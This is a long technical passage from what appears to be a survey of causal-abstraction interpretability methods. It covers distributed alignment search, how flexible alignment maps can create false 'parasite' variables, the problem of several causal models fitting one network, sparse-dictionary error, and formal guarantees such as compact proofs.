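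Whole-state patching measures how much of an effect passes through a site, but not which direction carries it. Comparing a direction's effect with the whole state's doesn't flag the diagonal in the three-unit network, because the two effects are equal. It does flag the residual direction for name positions in GPT-2, whose effect is larger than the whole state's, even though removing the disconnected component barely weakened that effect and the direction closely matches what the name-copying heads read. The extra effect shouldn't be treated as evidence about the network, but it doesn't by itself show that the direction is wrong.

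Whole-state patching is also a suitable reference only when the causal model predicts the source's own answer. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, copying only the carry should give 81, while copying the whole final state gives 29. To succeed, DAS would have to produce a different answer from whole-state patching. The same is true of a swap that should change a city's continent but not its language. DAS's lead over whole-state patching in benchmarks like RAVEL is therefore not necessarily an excess in the sense discussed here, and an experimenter would need another reference for the size of the effect.

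Copying the source state at one position, before the final state, leaves the other positions at their base values. This mixture can have a larger effect than the source input itself. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at the adjective and the verb at layer 14 produced 120% of the total effect on the sentiment task, without any learned direction. Interventions inside the network should therefore be compared with whole-state patching at the same site, not with the total effect.

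The route test can also miss a site that the network uses. It copies only the last token of each region and adds at most one other region, so it misses any contribution that depends on three regions together. Whole-state patching also always measures a net effect. If a state contains one signal for the source's answer and an equally strong one against it, copying both will change nothing, even though a direction that isolates one of them may capture something real. Pairs that differ in only one feature make this less likely, but they can't rule out two opposing signals about that feature.

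## Flexible alignment maps and false variables

A swap can produce an effect that the network would never produce by itself. More seriously, the whole causal model can come from the experimenter rather than the network. An alignment map expresses a state in new coordinates, and the more freely the experimenter can choose the map, the more of the computation the map can do instead of the network.

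### A map for every algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, some map matches any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The match is perfect for every swap that copies values from real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- *Countable inputs.* We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
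- *No collisions.* Different inputs produce different states at every layer. For transformers with random weights, Sutter and colleagues prove that this is practically certain if we ignore rounding.
- *Reachable answers.* At every layer, each possible answer has some state from which the network gives it.
- *Enough room.* The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
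- *Correct answers.* The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network reaches its answers.

The proof constructs a map that gives every state its own code number in every coordinate. This is possible because the inputs produce only countably many states, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. Any one coordinate therefore identifies the input, and so determines the value of any variable in any algorithm.

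Suppose the map turns the state for 27 + 64 into the coordinates (2764, 2764) and the state for 18 + 11 into (1811, 1811). We assign the first coordinate to the carry. Copying it from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 gives (1811, 2764). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which state the inverse map sends it to. The pair identifies both inputs, and the carry algorithm gives 81 for 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11. We therefore choose an unused state from which the network answers 81. By the third assumption, such states exist and far outnumber the possible swaps.

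The network now gives the predicted answer only because the map contains the result. We could assign the same coordinate to a different variable, such as whether the first number is even, and redefine the map's inverse to match.

In this construction, the network's own answer matters only when the base and the source are the same input. Every other swap produces a state that we chose for the answer it gives. A network that can't do the task might therefore pass almost every swap test, even though the theorem doesn't cover such a network.

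### Matching untrained networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map. To see whether it does, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: the raw neurons, a rotation, and a *reversible network*, which is a small neural network with an exact inverse. They began with the equality task, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With rotations, swaps of the two equality relations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps these variables. With reversible networks, the swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

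One causal model, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, didn't fit any of the maps. Its IIA stayed near 50%, although the theorem implies a perfect map exists. The reversible network was probably too small to represent that map. When trained on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those same examples, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55%.

The next experiment used name completion and four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the first or the second of the two names reappears as the giver. Only the two larger models learned this task. But with a reversible network as the alignment map, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% when their weights were random. The two small models scored lower after training than before.

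The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. Rotations reached nearly perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

Researchers who use only rotations can miss a variable that the network stores in a curved form, but with a more flexible map they can appear to find a variable that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and nobody has a principled way to choose the right amount of flexibility. The same problem arose earlier with probes, since a complex enough probe can memorise its labels.

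Allowing only linear maps would lose little if networks always stored variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some variables that way. Sutter and colleagues are less confident, and cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Part of this disagreement is about what "linear" means, since a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can find that plane even if no single direction encodes the day.

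### Parasite features

Linear maps can't memorise inputs as the map in the proof does, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter and colleagues, November 2026) showed that they can still create false variables.

A variable in a causal model has a value that depends on the input and affects the answer. A *parasite feature* gets these two properties from different directions. The *discriminative direction* separates inputs by the variable's value, and the *steering direction* changes the output as the causal model requires. The two directions are unrelated in the network, and only the alignment map connects them.

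For example, suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and one direction in some layer determines whether it outputs "is" or "are". We copy the model and add a neuron to that layer that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. No later component reads the neuron, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Now consider an absurd causal model in which the subject's gender determines the number of the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

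Suppose the relevant part of the state is two numbers, the gender neuron and the number direction, and the model outputs "are" when the second is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the man's state might be (−1, −0.5) and the woman's (1, −0.5). The difference from the man's state to the woman's is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal between the two axes is (1, 1). Replacing the man's component along this diagonal with the woman's changes his state to (0, 0.5) and the verb to "are". The reverse swap changes the woman's state to (0, −1.5), and the verb is still "is". Swapping between two men or two women changes nothing. Gender therefore seems to control the verb, although no component reads the gender neuron.

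The geometry is the same as for a disconnected and a dormant direction. But this steering direction is dormant only because we chose singular subjects, and plural subjects regularly move the state along it. A swap may therefore produce a state that the model often reaches from other inputs, so a check for unnatural states could miss it. The discriminative direction might also affect the output, since a real model might use it to choose between "he" and "she".

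Whole-state patching would expose the false variable in this example, because copying everything from the woman's sentence into the man's leaves the verb as "is". The same comparison can't expose a false carry, since even a genuine carry swap should give a different answer from whole-state patching.

### When a linear map can join two directions

When a rotation swaps one coordinate, it reads and writes along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction $r$ and write along another, $w$:

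$$h' = h_b + \big(r^\top (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r^\top w = 1$$

It can therefore read the discriminative direction, add a movement along the steering direction, and make that movement as large as necessary. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can fit a false variable perfectly under three conditions:

1. Pushing the state far enough along the steering direction forces one of the causal model's two possible outputs, and pushing it far enough the other way forces the other.
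2. The discriminative direction separates the two groups of inputs, with a clear gap between them.
3. Within each group, the states are close together along the discriminative direction, compared with how far they are from the points where steering takes over.

The third condition also requires that the two directions not be parallel. If they are perpendicular, and the map moves the state $\lambda$ units along the steering direction for every unit it reads, we need

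$$\frac{\text{largest push needed}}{\text{smallest gap between groups}} < \lambda < \frac{\text{largest harmless push}}{\text{largest spread within a group}}$$

Suppose one group lies between 0.9 and 1.1 along the discriminative direction and the other between −1.1 and −0.9. Along the steering direction, the states lie between −2 and 2, and the output changes only beyond 5 or −5. The groups are 1.8 apart, and a swap between them may have to move a state by 7, from −2 to 5, so $\lambda$ must exceed 3.9. Each group spans 0.2, and a swap within a group must move a state by less than 3 so that a state at 2 doesn't reach 5, so $\lambda$ must be below 15. With $\lambda = 5$, swaps between groups move the state by at least 9 and swaps within a group by at most 1, so every swap gives the predicted answer.

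The proof also assumes that the network gives the same answer as the causal model when nobody intervenes. This holds for addition but not for gender and verbs, since the network outputs "is" after a singular feminine subject. In the verb experiment, Sutter and colleagues therefore required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender not change the output.

Rotations can't amplify a movement, so they need a much larger gap. In this example, each group would have to lie more than 7 units from the centre instead of 0.9. A second theorem shows that rotations can also fit false variables when the gap is large enough and the states within each group vary little.

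### Gender, sentiment and the carry

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each one rotates the state, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two rotated coordinates. The intervention swaps the first of the two resulting coordinates.

In Pythia-1B, these maps made the gender of the subject control the number of the verb on new sentences. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap using these maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both these maps and rotations multiplied the odds by about 12. Restricting the search to rotations therefore may not prevent it from finding false variables.

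Sutter and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". They trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the sentence was about food or entertainment. Copying the topic from one kind of sentence into the other made the intended sentiment word about 37 times more likely relative to its opposite, regardless of the adjectives. All the nouns and adjectives in the test were new to the map.

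A carry is a plausible variable, unlike these two. Rotations had revealed only faint signs of one in Llama-3.1 8B, while the more flexible maps controlled the answer well, best at layer 20. Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. For every amount, at least 96.6% of the swaps succeeded. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 could therefore give 84 about as reliably as 81.

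If an alignment map also succeeds with a carry worth 7, which no sensible method of addition contains, then its success with a carry worth 10 is weak evidence that the model uses one. The model may still use a carry worth 10, because a real variable would pass the same test.

Deleting the plane was more informative. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% when intact and an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. Accuracy after the random deletions varied by about 0.13 percentage points, so the plane may matter very slightly. Later components could have compensated, but the simplest explanation is that the model hardly uses this plane to add. It may still compute a carry elsewhere, or in a form that linear maps can't find.

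### Where the inputs lie in the plane

The linear part of these maps acts on only two coordinates, so we can plot what happens in that plane. For each point in a sweep across the plane, Sutter and colleagues took a random test prompt, moved its state to that point without changing anything outside the plane, and recorded how the output changed.

For the carry and for gender, the unaltered prompts lay in a zone where the output stayed the same. The two groups of prompts were at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the two regions where the output changed were at opposite ends of the other. Moving a state from one group to the other therefore brings it no closer to either region. The swap reaches those regions because the map converts movement along the first diagonal into movement along the second.

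As a control, they trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, where a singular subject takes "is" and a plural subject takes "are". Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. The direction that separates the inputs also steers the output, as we would expect of a variable the model uses. So the drawing doesn't make every variable found by a flexible map look false.

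The prompts' positions in such a drawing are better evidence than the angles. The learned map stretches the plane, which can turn a slanted angle into a right angle, but it can't move a prompt from one output region into another.

Sutter and colleagues don't define exactly when two directions are causally unrelated. They suggest two signs, either that the directions concern unrelated concepts or that moving along one doesn't shift the point at which the other changes the output. The first sign is clear for gender and verb number but doesn't help with the carry, because carrying a one and adding ten are related concepts, and the experiment was meant to test whether the model connects them.

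### Testing on new inputs

One safeguard is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data in a relevant way. In the name-completion experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the reversible network no longer worked on the model with random weights. It still scored 100% on the trained model, where a rotation also did fairly well. The map for the random model had apparently learned about particular names. Wu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they transferred directions found in a random network.

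Testing on new inputs is less effective at exposing false variables built from distinctions the model already makes. The map that linked topic to sentiment worked on new nouns and adjectives because the model already separates food from entertainment and positive from negative words. The map only had to learn how to join these two general directions, so it didn't need to memorise any words.

A harder test is to use the same directions for another task. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) started with prompts that give a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, and then mention the cup again. They used DAS to find directions that select which colour the model gives. They then applied these directions, without further training, to prompts where the second colour belonged to a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation.

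They compared the result with the effect of random subspaces of the same size. Their *transfer index* is

$$\frac{\text{success on other kinds of prompt} - \text{success of random subspaces}}{\text{success on the original kind} - \text{success of random subspaces}}$$

An index of 0 means the part does no better than random directions, and 1 means it works as well on the new prompts as on the old ones. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set before the test, was 0.7. With eight dimensions, the average index was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Some runs in Qwen and Falcon3 fell below 0.7.

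### Choosing a baseline

Subtracting the effect of random directions changed the results considerably. These are the shares of swaps in Qwen2.5-3B that produced the intended colour:

| Directions swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference of means | 58.3% |
| One direction from DAS | 88.3% |
| Two directions from DAS | 96.7% |
| Four directions from DAS | 100% |

A random direction scores 58.3%, which makes the score of 88.3% less impressive. The difference of means does no better than a random direction. Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to information that leaks through any direction. But a random direction usually overlaps very little with any particular signal, so some of these successes may be answers the model would have given without a swap.

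Random directions are still too weak a baseline for parasites, because a parasite depends on a precise combination of two directions that a random choice will almost never hit. A stricter baseline is to train the same kind of map on a variable that the network can't plausibly have, such as a carry worth 7, and measure how much better the proposed variable does. Researchers have used similar control tasks for probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym applied the idea to swaps. By this standard, the flexible maps provide almost no evidence of a carry in Llama.

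Steele and colleagues give three reasons why the theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't undermine their result: their map is linear, they subtract the random baseline, and their directions yield predictions that a mere fit would not. *Parasite Features*, which appeared four months later, weakens the first two reasons. Transfer to other kinds of prompt is better evidence, though a parasite feature could also transfer if the new prompts shared both its discriminative and its steering direction.

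They also predicted that different directions would control what the model reports and what it infers. They gave the models a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, directions trained on the reported colour always changed the colour and never changed the person. Directions trained on the person always changed the person and changed the colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where directions trained on the colour changed the person 49% of the time. This shows that the two outputs respond to different directions. But a direction that steered the model towards a colour word would also change the report without changing the inference, so the result doesn't rule out a parasite.

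### Requiring necessity

Requiring that the network need the part, as well as respond to it, would have rejected the carry plane in Llama, but it would not reject every parasite. In the example of the man and the woman, the plane contains both the gender neuron and the direction that actually controls the verb's number. Deleting the plane would ruin the model's subject-verb agreement, and someone might take this as proof that the false variable was necessary. A deletion test rejects a parasite only if the network doesn't need the steering direction for the task.

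Deleting the two directions separately would help. If deleting the gender neuron changes nothing while deleting the number direction destroys agreement, the part of the variable that separates the inputs doesn't affect the choice of verb. This test requires separating that part cleanly from the part that steers the output, which might not be possible in a larger subspace.

### When several causal models fit

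Even a properly conducted search can have more than one successful result, a problem researchers call *non-identifiability*. Sutter and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Méloux and others as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several of its subspaces. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a network and a causal model.

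The causal models with carries worth 1 to 10 are an example. All ten give the correct sum if nobody intervenes, and they differ only in what happens when someone changes the carry. With a suitable map, Llama matches each of them almost every time, even though they can't all describe how Llama adds.

Parasites are a separate problem from having many maps that fit the same causal model. Even if only one map fit, it might still join two unrelated directions. But parasites are easy to create, so they add many alignments to the ones that a stricter method would accept.

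Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If two directions together hold one variable, we can rotate the axes within their plane without changing what the plane does. The theorem Zaghw and colleagues proved in October 2026 covers this case and any other invertible change within a variable's own block of coordinates.

Some methods recover each block as a whole but not the axes inside it, which is called *block identifiability*. Two such methods may learn different coordinates from the same data and still support the same causal model. Interventions should therefore replace a whole block, because setting a single coordinate may change something different under each method.

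A particular causal model may even still hold after a change that mixes two blocks. Suppose one block holds the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, the other holds $x_3$ and $x_4$, and the causal model has one variable per block, which records whether the block's two bits differ. If we flip both $x_1$ and $x_2$ whenever $x_3$ is 1, the new first block depends on the second. But flipping both bits never changes whether they differ, so this causal model still holds. A causal model that used the value of $x_1$ itself would fail, because the flip changes that value.

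Setting a variable may also leave open which numbers to write into its block. In this example, "the bits differ" could be written as (0, 1) or (1, 0). The causal model treats the two as equivalent, so the experimenter needs a further rule for choosing between them.

Zaghw and colleagues used such a rule in a small experiment with artificial data, choosing the permitted block value closest to the current one. They trained a reference autoencoder, which compresses data and reconstructs it, along with ten others, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They made an edit in the reference model and translated it into the coordinates of each of the four. The error in the results, scaled by the variation in the data, was between 0.009 and 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. This was a favourable setting because the autoencoders had the same two-block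 structure as the process that generated the data, and the researchers used the known values of the variables to match variables to blocks.

The theorem assumes that we already know the blocks and have an exact causal abstraction. It gives no way to find them in a language model or to tell a real variable from a false one. A parasite that satisfied the definition exactly in one set of coordinates would also satisfy it in all the equivalent ones.

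## How much behaviour the small model leaves unexplained

Even when IIA is high, the remainder can determine the answer for some group of inputs. The remainder is therefore irrelevant only for a particular set of inputs and a particular measure of behaviour.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a network answers "yes" when the score $a + b$ is positive. The part of the residual stream that the causal model describes holds $a$, which is 1 or −1 equally often, and the rest holds $b$. On nine tenths of the inputs, $b$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and is independent of $a$. On the other tenth, $b = 3a$. In the causal model, the answer depends only on $a$, and this correctly predicts the network's answer on every input as long as nobody intervenes.

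Now we copy $a$ between random pairs of inputs. If the base is an ordinary input, the answer always follows the copied value, so the IIA is 100%. If the base is one of the rare inputs, $b$ outweighs $a$ and the answer never changes. The causal model predicts no change whenever the source has the same $a$, which happens half the time, so the IIA is 50%. The overall figure is

$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%$$

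Even the 50% score on the rare inputs overstates how well the small model explains them, because it comes entirely from swaps that weren't supposed to change the answer. On swaps that should change the answer, the score is 0%.

Freezing the remainder at its average would leave every answer right, as it did in the earlier example of a copy in the remainder. But if the score is the log-odds of "yes", the probability of the right answer on the rare inputs would fall from 98% to 73%. Replacing the remainder with one from a random input also reveals the problem, but changes only 5% of the answers.

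A causal model that failed on a random 5% of swaps would have the same IIA of 95%. To tell the two cases apart, we have to check which inputs the failures come from.

### Sorting inputs by where the swaps work

*Bucketing the Good Apples* turns this into a procedure:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap can't be blamed on a failure at the task.
2. Choose a part for the variable, with DAS or by taking the whole state.
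3. Swap the part in both directions between every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer.
4. Look for a large group, or *bucket*, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finding the largest one exactly is too slow, so the algorithm starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group densest. Set the best group aside and repeat.
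5. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The IIA inside a bucket is high because the algorithm chose the bucket's inputs for their high IIA. With the classifier, the bucket can also be tested on inputs that weren't used in that selection.

In the first task, GPT-2 small learned to judge whether "(p and q) or r" is true, where p, q and r are comparisons between tokens. DAS found a direction that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The buckets divided the inputs by whether "p and q" was true. When "p and q" is false, the answer is r, so the direction probably holds only r.

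The 78% fits this explanation. Each comparison is true half the time, so "p and q" is true a quarter of the time. If the part holds only r, a swap fails when the source's r is false and "p and q" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. The expected IIA is

$$1 - 0.5 \times (2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75) \approx 81\%$$

In half of these failures, "p and q" is true in the base input. The rest of the residual stream then keeps the answer at "true" whatever the experimenter copies into the part.

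The researchers then made "p and q" a separate variable and repeated the procedure at an earlier layer, where the buckets separated p from q. They describe this as recovering the causal model from scratch. This was easier than it would be for a real task, because they had written the formula themselves and knew which distinctions to look for.

The second task gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. The causal model had one variable, the list position of the statement the question was about. The researchers swapped the whole state at layer 15 on the last token. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the causal model worked well for the first three positions and the last one. A classifier based on position picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one based on dictionary features reached 98%.

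The third task was the language attribute in RAVEL. In Llama-3.1 8B, a part found by multi-task DAS had an IIA of 14.3% on new pairs. Bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. These figures are much weaker evidence than the 98% in Gemma. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", so a part with no effect would pass. The Gemma bucket contains several positions, and swaps between them have to change the answer.

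### Combining causal models

If a causal model fits only some inputs, a different one may fit the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own causal model. Inputs that no candidate fits are assigned to a trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. This model is always accurate but explains nothing, so the *strength* of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

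The experimenter sets a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For each candidate model, the algorithm scores every pair of inputs 1 if both swaps gave the answer that candidate predicted, 0.5 if one did and 0 if neither did. It ranks the inputs by how well they score with the others and adds them to a group in that order while the group's average stays above the minimum. It then assigns the inputs in the largest group to the candidate that produced it, and starts again with the remaining inputs.

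Pîslar and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. With DAS, they could find each number separately up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. In between, several partial sums fitted some of the time. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because the model can attend to the first number while processing the second, but not yet to the third. At layer 7, combinations of causal models covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum IIA was 90% or higher.

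The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a minimum IIA of 100%, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. At a minimum of 80%, every causal model, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 80% on this task isn't enough to determine which model is right.

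The coverage figures overstate how much behaviour the models explain, because the algorithm scores only swaps between inputs in the same group. If two groups contain 50% and 25% of the inputs, they cover 75% of the inputs but only 31% of the pairs ($0.5^2 + 0.25^2$). The algorithm also chooses the groups using the same swaps that it scores, so some of the gain over single models comes from having more ways to fit those swaps.

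Still, there is good reason to expect mixtures. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) automatically grouped pieces of text by what a small language model was doing when it predicted the next token. One group consisted of sequences that count upwards. The model continued some of them using general features for "the next item", and others using features that recognise a specific pattern, such as an earlier "A3" when the text has reached "A" again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a study may correctly identify one mechanism and miss others that produce the same behaviour.

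### The error of a sparse dictionary

Sparse autoencoders leave a different kind of remainder. A dictionary of features approximates a state $h$ as

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and each feature has a direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i$. The error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. It isn't confined to a fixed subspace. It can point in a different direction for every input, including along features that are already in the dictionary, so we can't remove it with a projection.

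Many studies simply discard the error. Marks and colleagues keep it as a node in their circuits, alongside the features. For each node, they estimate how much the output would change if the node took its value from another input, by multiplying the change in the node by the gradient of the output. They keep the nodes with the largest estimated effects and fix all the others at their averages. They then compute

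$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node fixed at its average.

About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the preference. With individual neurons, it took roughly 1,500 and 50,000 to account for half. But this comparison isn't fair, because an error node counts as one node even though it is an entire vector. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream sharply reduced the models' performance, and adding more features to the circuit could not restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP components reduced performance less.

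Deleting only a few of the most important features, with every error left in place, was enough to eliminate the preference for the right verb. So the errors can't do the task by themselves, although the models do badly without them. Some of the damage from removing the errors may come from the unnatural states this creates.

Circuits small enough for people to read explain less of the model's behaviour. For one grammatical construction, Marks and colleagues kept the circuits to a manageable size, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21.

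Some of the error is structure that a better dictionary could learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. A linear map could predict much of the general dictionaries' error. The clinical dictionaries left less error on clinical text, and a larger share of it was non-linear.

The usual measure of the error, the fraction of variance unexplained, can make it look much smaller than it is. In many models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, and dictionaries reproduce this direction almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that if this direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

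$$\text{unexplained share of everything else} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - w_1}$$

With $w_1 = 0.9$, a reported error of 5% means that half of the remaining variance is missing. In the layers of Qwen3-8B where one coordinate has 99.98% of the variance, a dictionary that reproduced only this coordinate would explain 99.98% of the variance.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of dictionary on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of them explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth found 99.9% of the features in this setting, but only 43% in a harder one.

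Even when the dictionary has captured the features, their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) switched the 16 most active features on and off in many combinations and left the rest of the state, including the error, unchanged. They then predicted the output by adding up the features' individual effects. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, this left only about 2% of the variation in the output unexplained, compared with 12% for randomly rotated coordinates in the same subspace.

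Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its performance on exam questions. Adding up the directions' individual effects worked much worse here, leaving 64% of the variation in performance unexplained. Including interactions between pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. A list of features and their separate effects can therefore leave behaviour unexplained even if the dictionary's error contributes nothing.

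### Guarantees instead of samples

All of these experiments test a finite number of inputs. Searching the remainder for damaging directions can show that the worst damage is at least a certain size, but showing that it is no larger requires a proof.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove such limits for small image classifiers. They divide a network into a circuit $C$ and its complement, which consists of all the other neurons or filters. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on an image $x$, and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ the output when the complement has the values $\alpha$ instead of its own. They require

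$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every $\alpha$ that the complement takes on any image in a continuous region. This is swap-invariance over infinitely many inputs, with a tolerance $\delta$. A verification program tracks the range of values that each layer can produce and checks that the difference never exceeds the tolerance.

The certified circuits were compared with circuits found the usual way, by fixing the complement at zero or at its average. Across four image datasets, only 33 to 63% of the usual circuits met the new requirement. The certified circuits always met it, by construction, and were about the same size. In a second experiment, the complement stayed at zero and the input image varied instead. Circuits chosen by testing sample images matched the full network throughout the input region in only 9.5 to 46.5% of cases.

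On one dataset, certifying a circuit took about 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the usual methods. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar verifiers to dictionary errors in language models. They collect the states that a sentence produces when its words are replaced with synonyms, and bound the error for every state in the region these span. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the largest error in any coordinate was typically below 1, which is about as much as the rewording can change the state. Both the bound and the largest errors they could find grew in later layers, so the growth wasn't just a weakness of the verifier. Training the layer 6 dictionary with the verifier in mind reduced its bound by about 90%.

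These guarantees cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff had to build the region separately at each layer from observed states, because the verifiers can't yet follow a whole set of inputs through a full language model.

### Proofs based on an explanation

*Compact proofs* use an explanation of a network to prove something about the network on all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with 151 small transformers. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The matrix that produces the attention scores is almost rank 1, with its largest component about 620 times the size of the next.

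The proof computes how far the explained terms put the right answer ahead, then subtracts the most that the unexplained terms could reduce that lead. If any lead remains, the network must be right on that input. The share of such inputs is a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues call this method *pessimal ablation* because it gives the unexplained terms their worst values instead of their average ones.

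Running the models on all 16.8 million inputs shows that their average accuracy is 99.92%, but this calculation uses no explanation at all. The proofs that rely more on the explanation are much shorter and guarantee less:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's main paths separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
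| Also use how attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also treat the attention scores as nearly rank 1 | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |

Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the drop from 99.92% to 67.5% comes from the proofs. For one type of proof, models got better guarantees when their attention scores were closer to rank 1, as we would expect if a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound.

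The guarantees weaken because worst cases add up faster than typical ones. Suppose the explained terms put the right answer ahead by 3, and each unexplained term shifts that lead up or down by 0.5. The proof succeeds with five unexplained terms, which can reduce the lead by at most 2.5, but fails with seven, which could reduce it by 3.5. If the directions are random, though, all seven shifts go against the right answer only once in 128 cases, so the network is right more than 99% of the time.

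When terms multiply, the bounds loosen even faster. The attention scores are a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a rank-1 approximation, the bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices first would show that the errors don't reinforce one another, but this makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest that typical-case estimates may have to replace worst-case bounds.

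Later work has extended the method to networks with MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. According to the paper, earlier explanations of these networks either treated the MLP as a black box or listed its output for every input. Its new explanation is that the MLP approximates an integral by summing over its neurons, which makes it possible to bound the error without checking every pair of inputs.

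Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful bound on accuracy. Proofs based on a new explanation that unifies the two guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. For the other 55%, the guarantee was lower, either because the explanation doesn't fully fit those networks or because the proof's bound is too loose.
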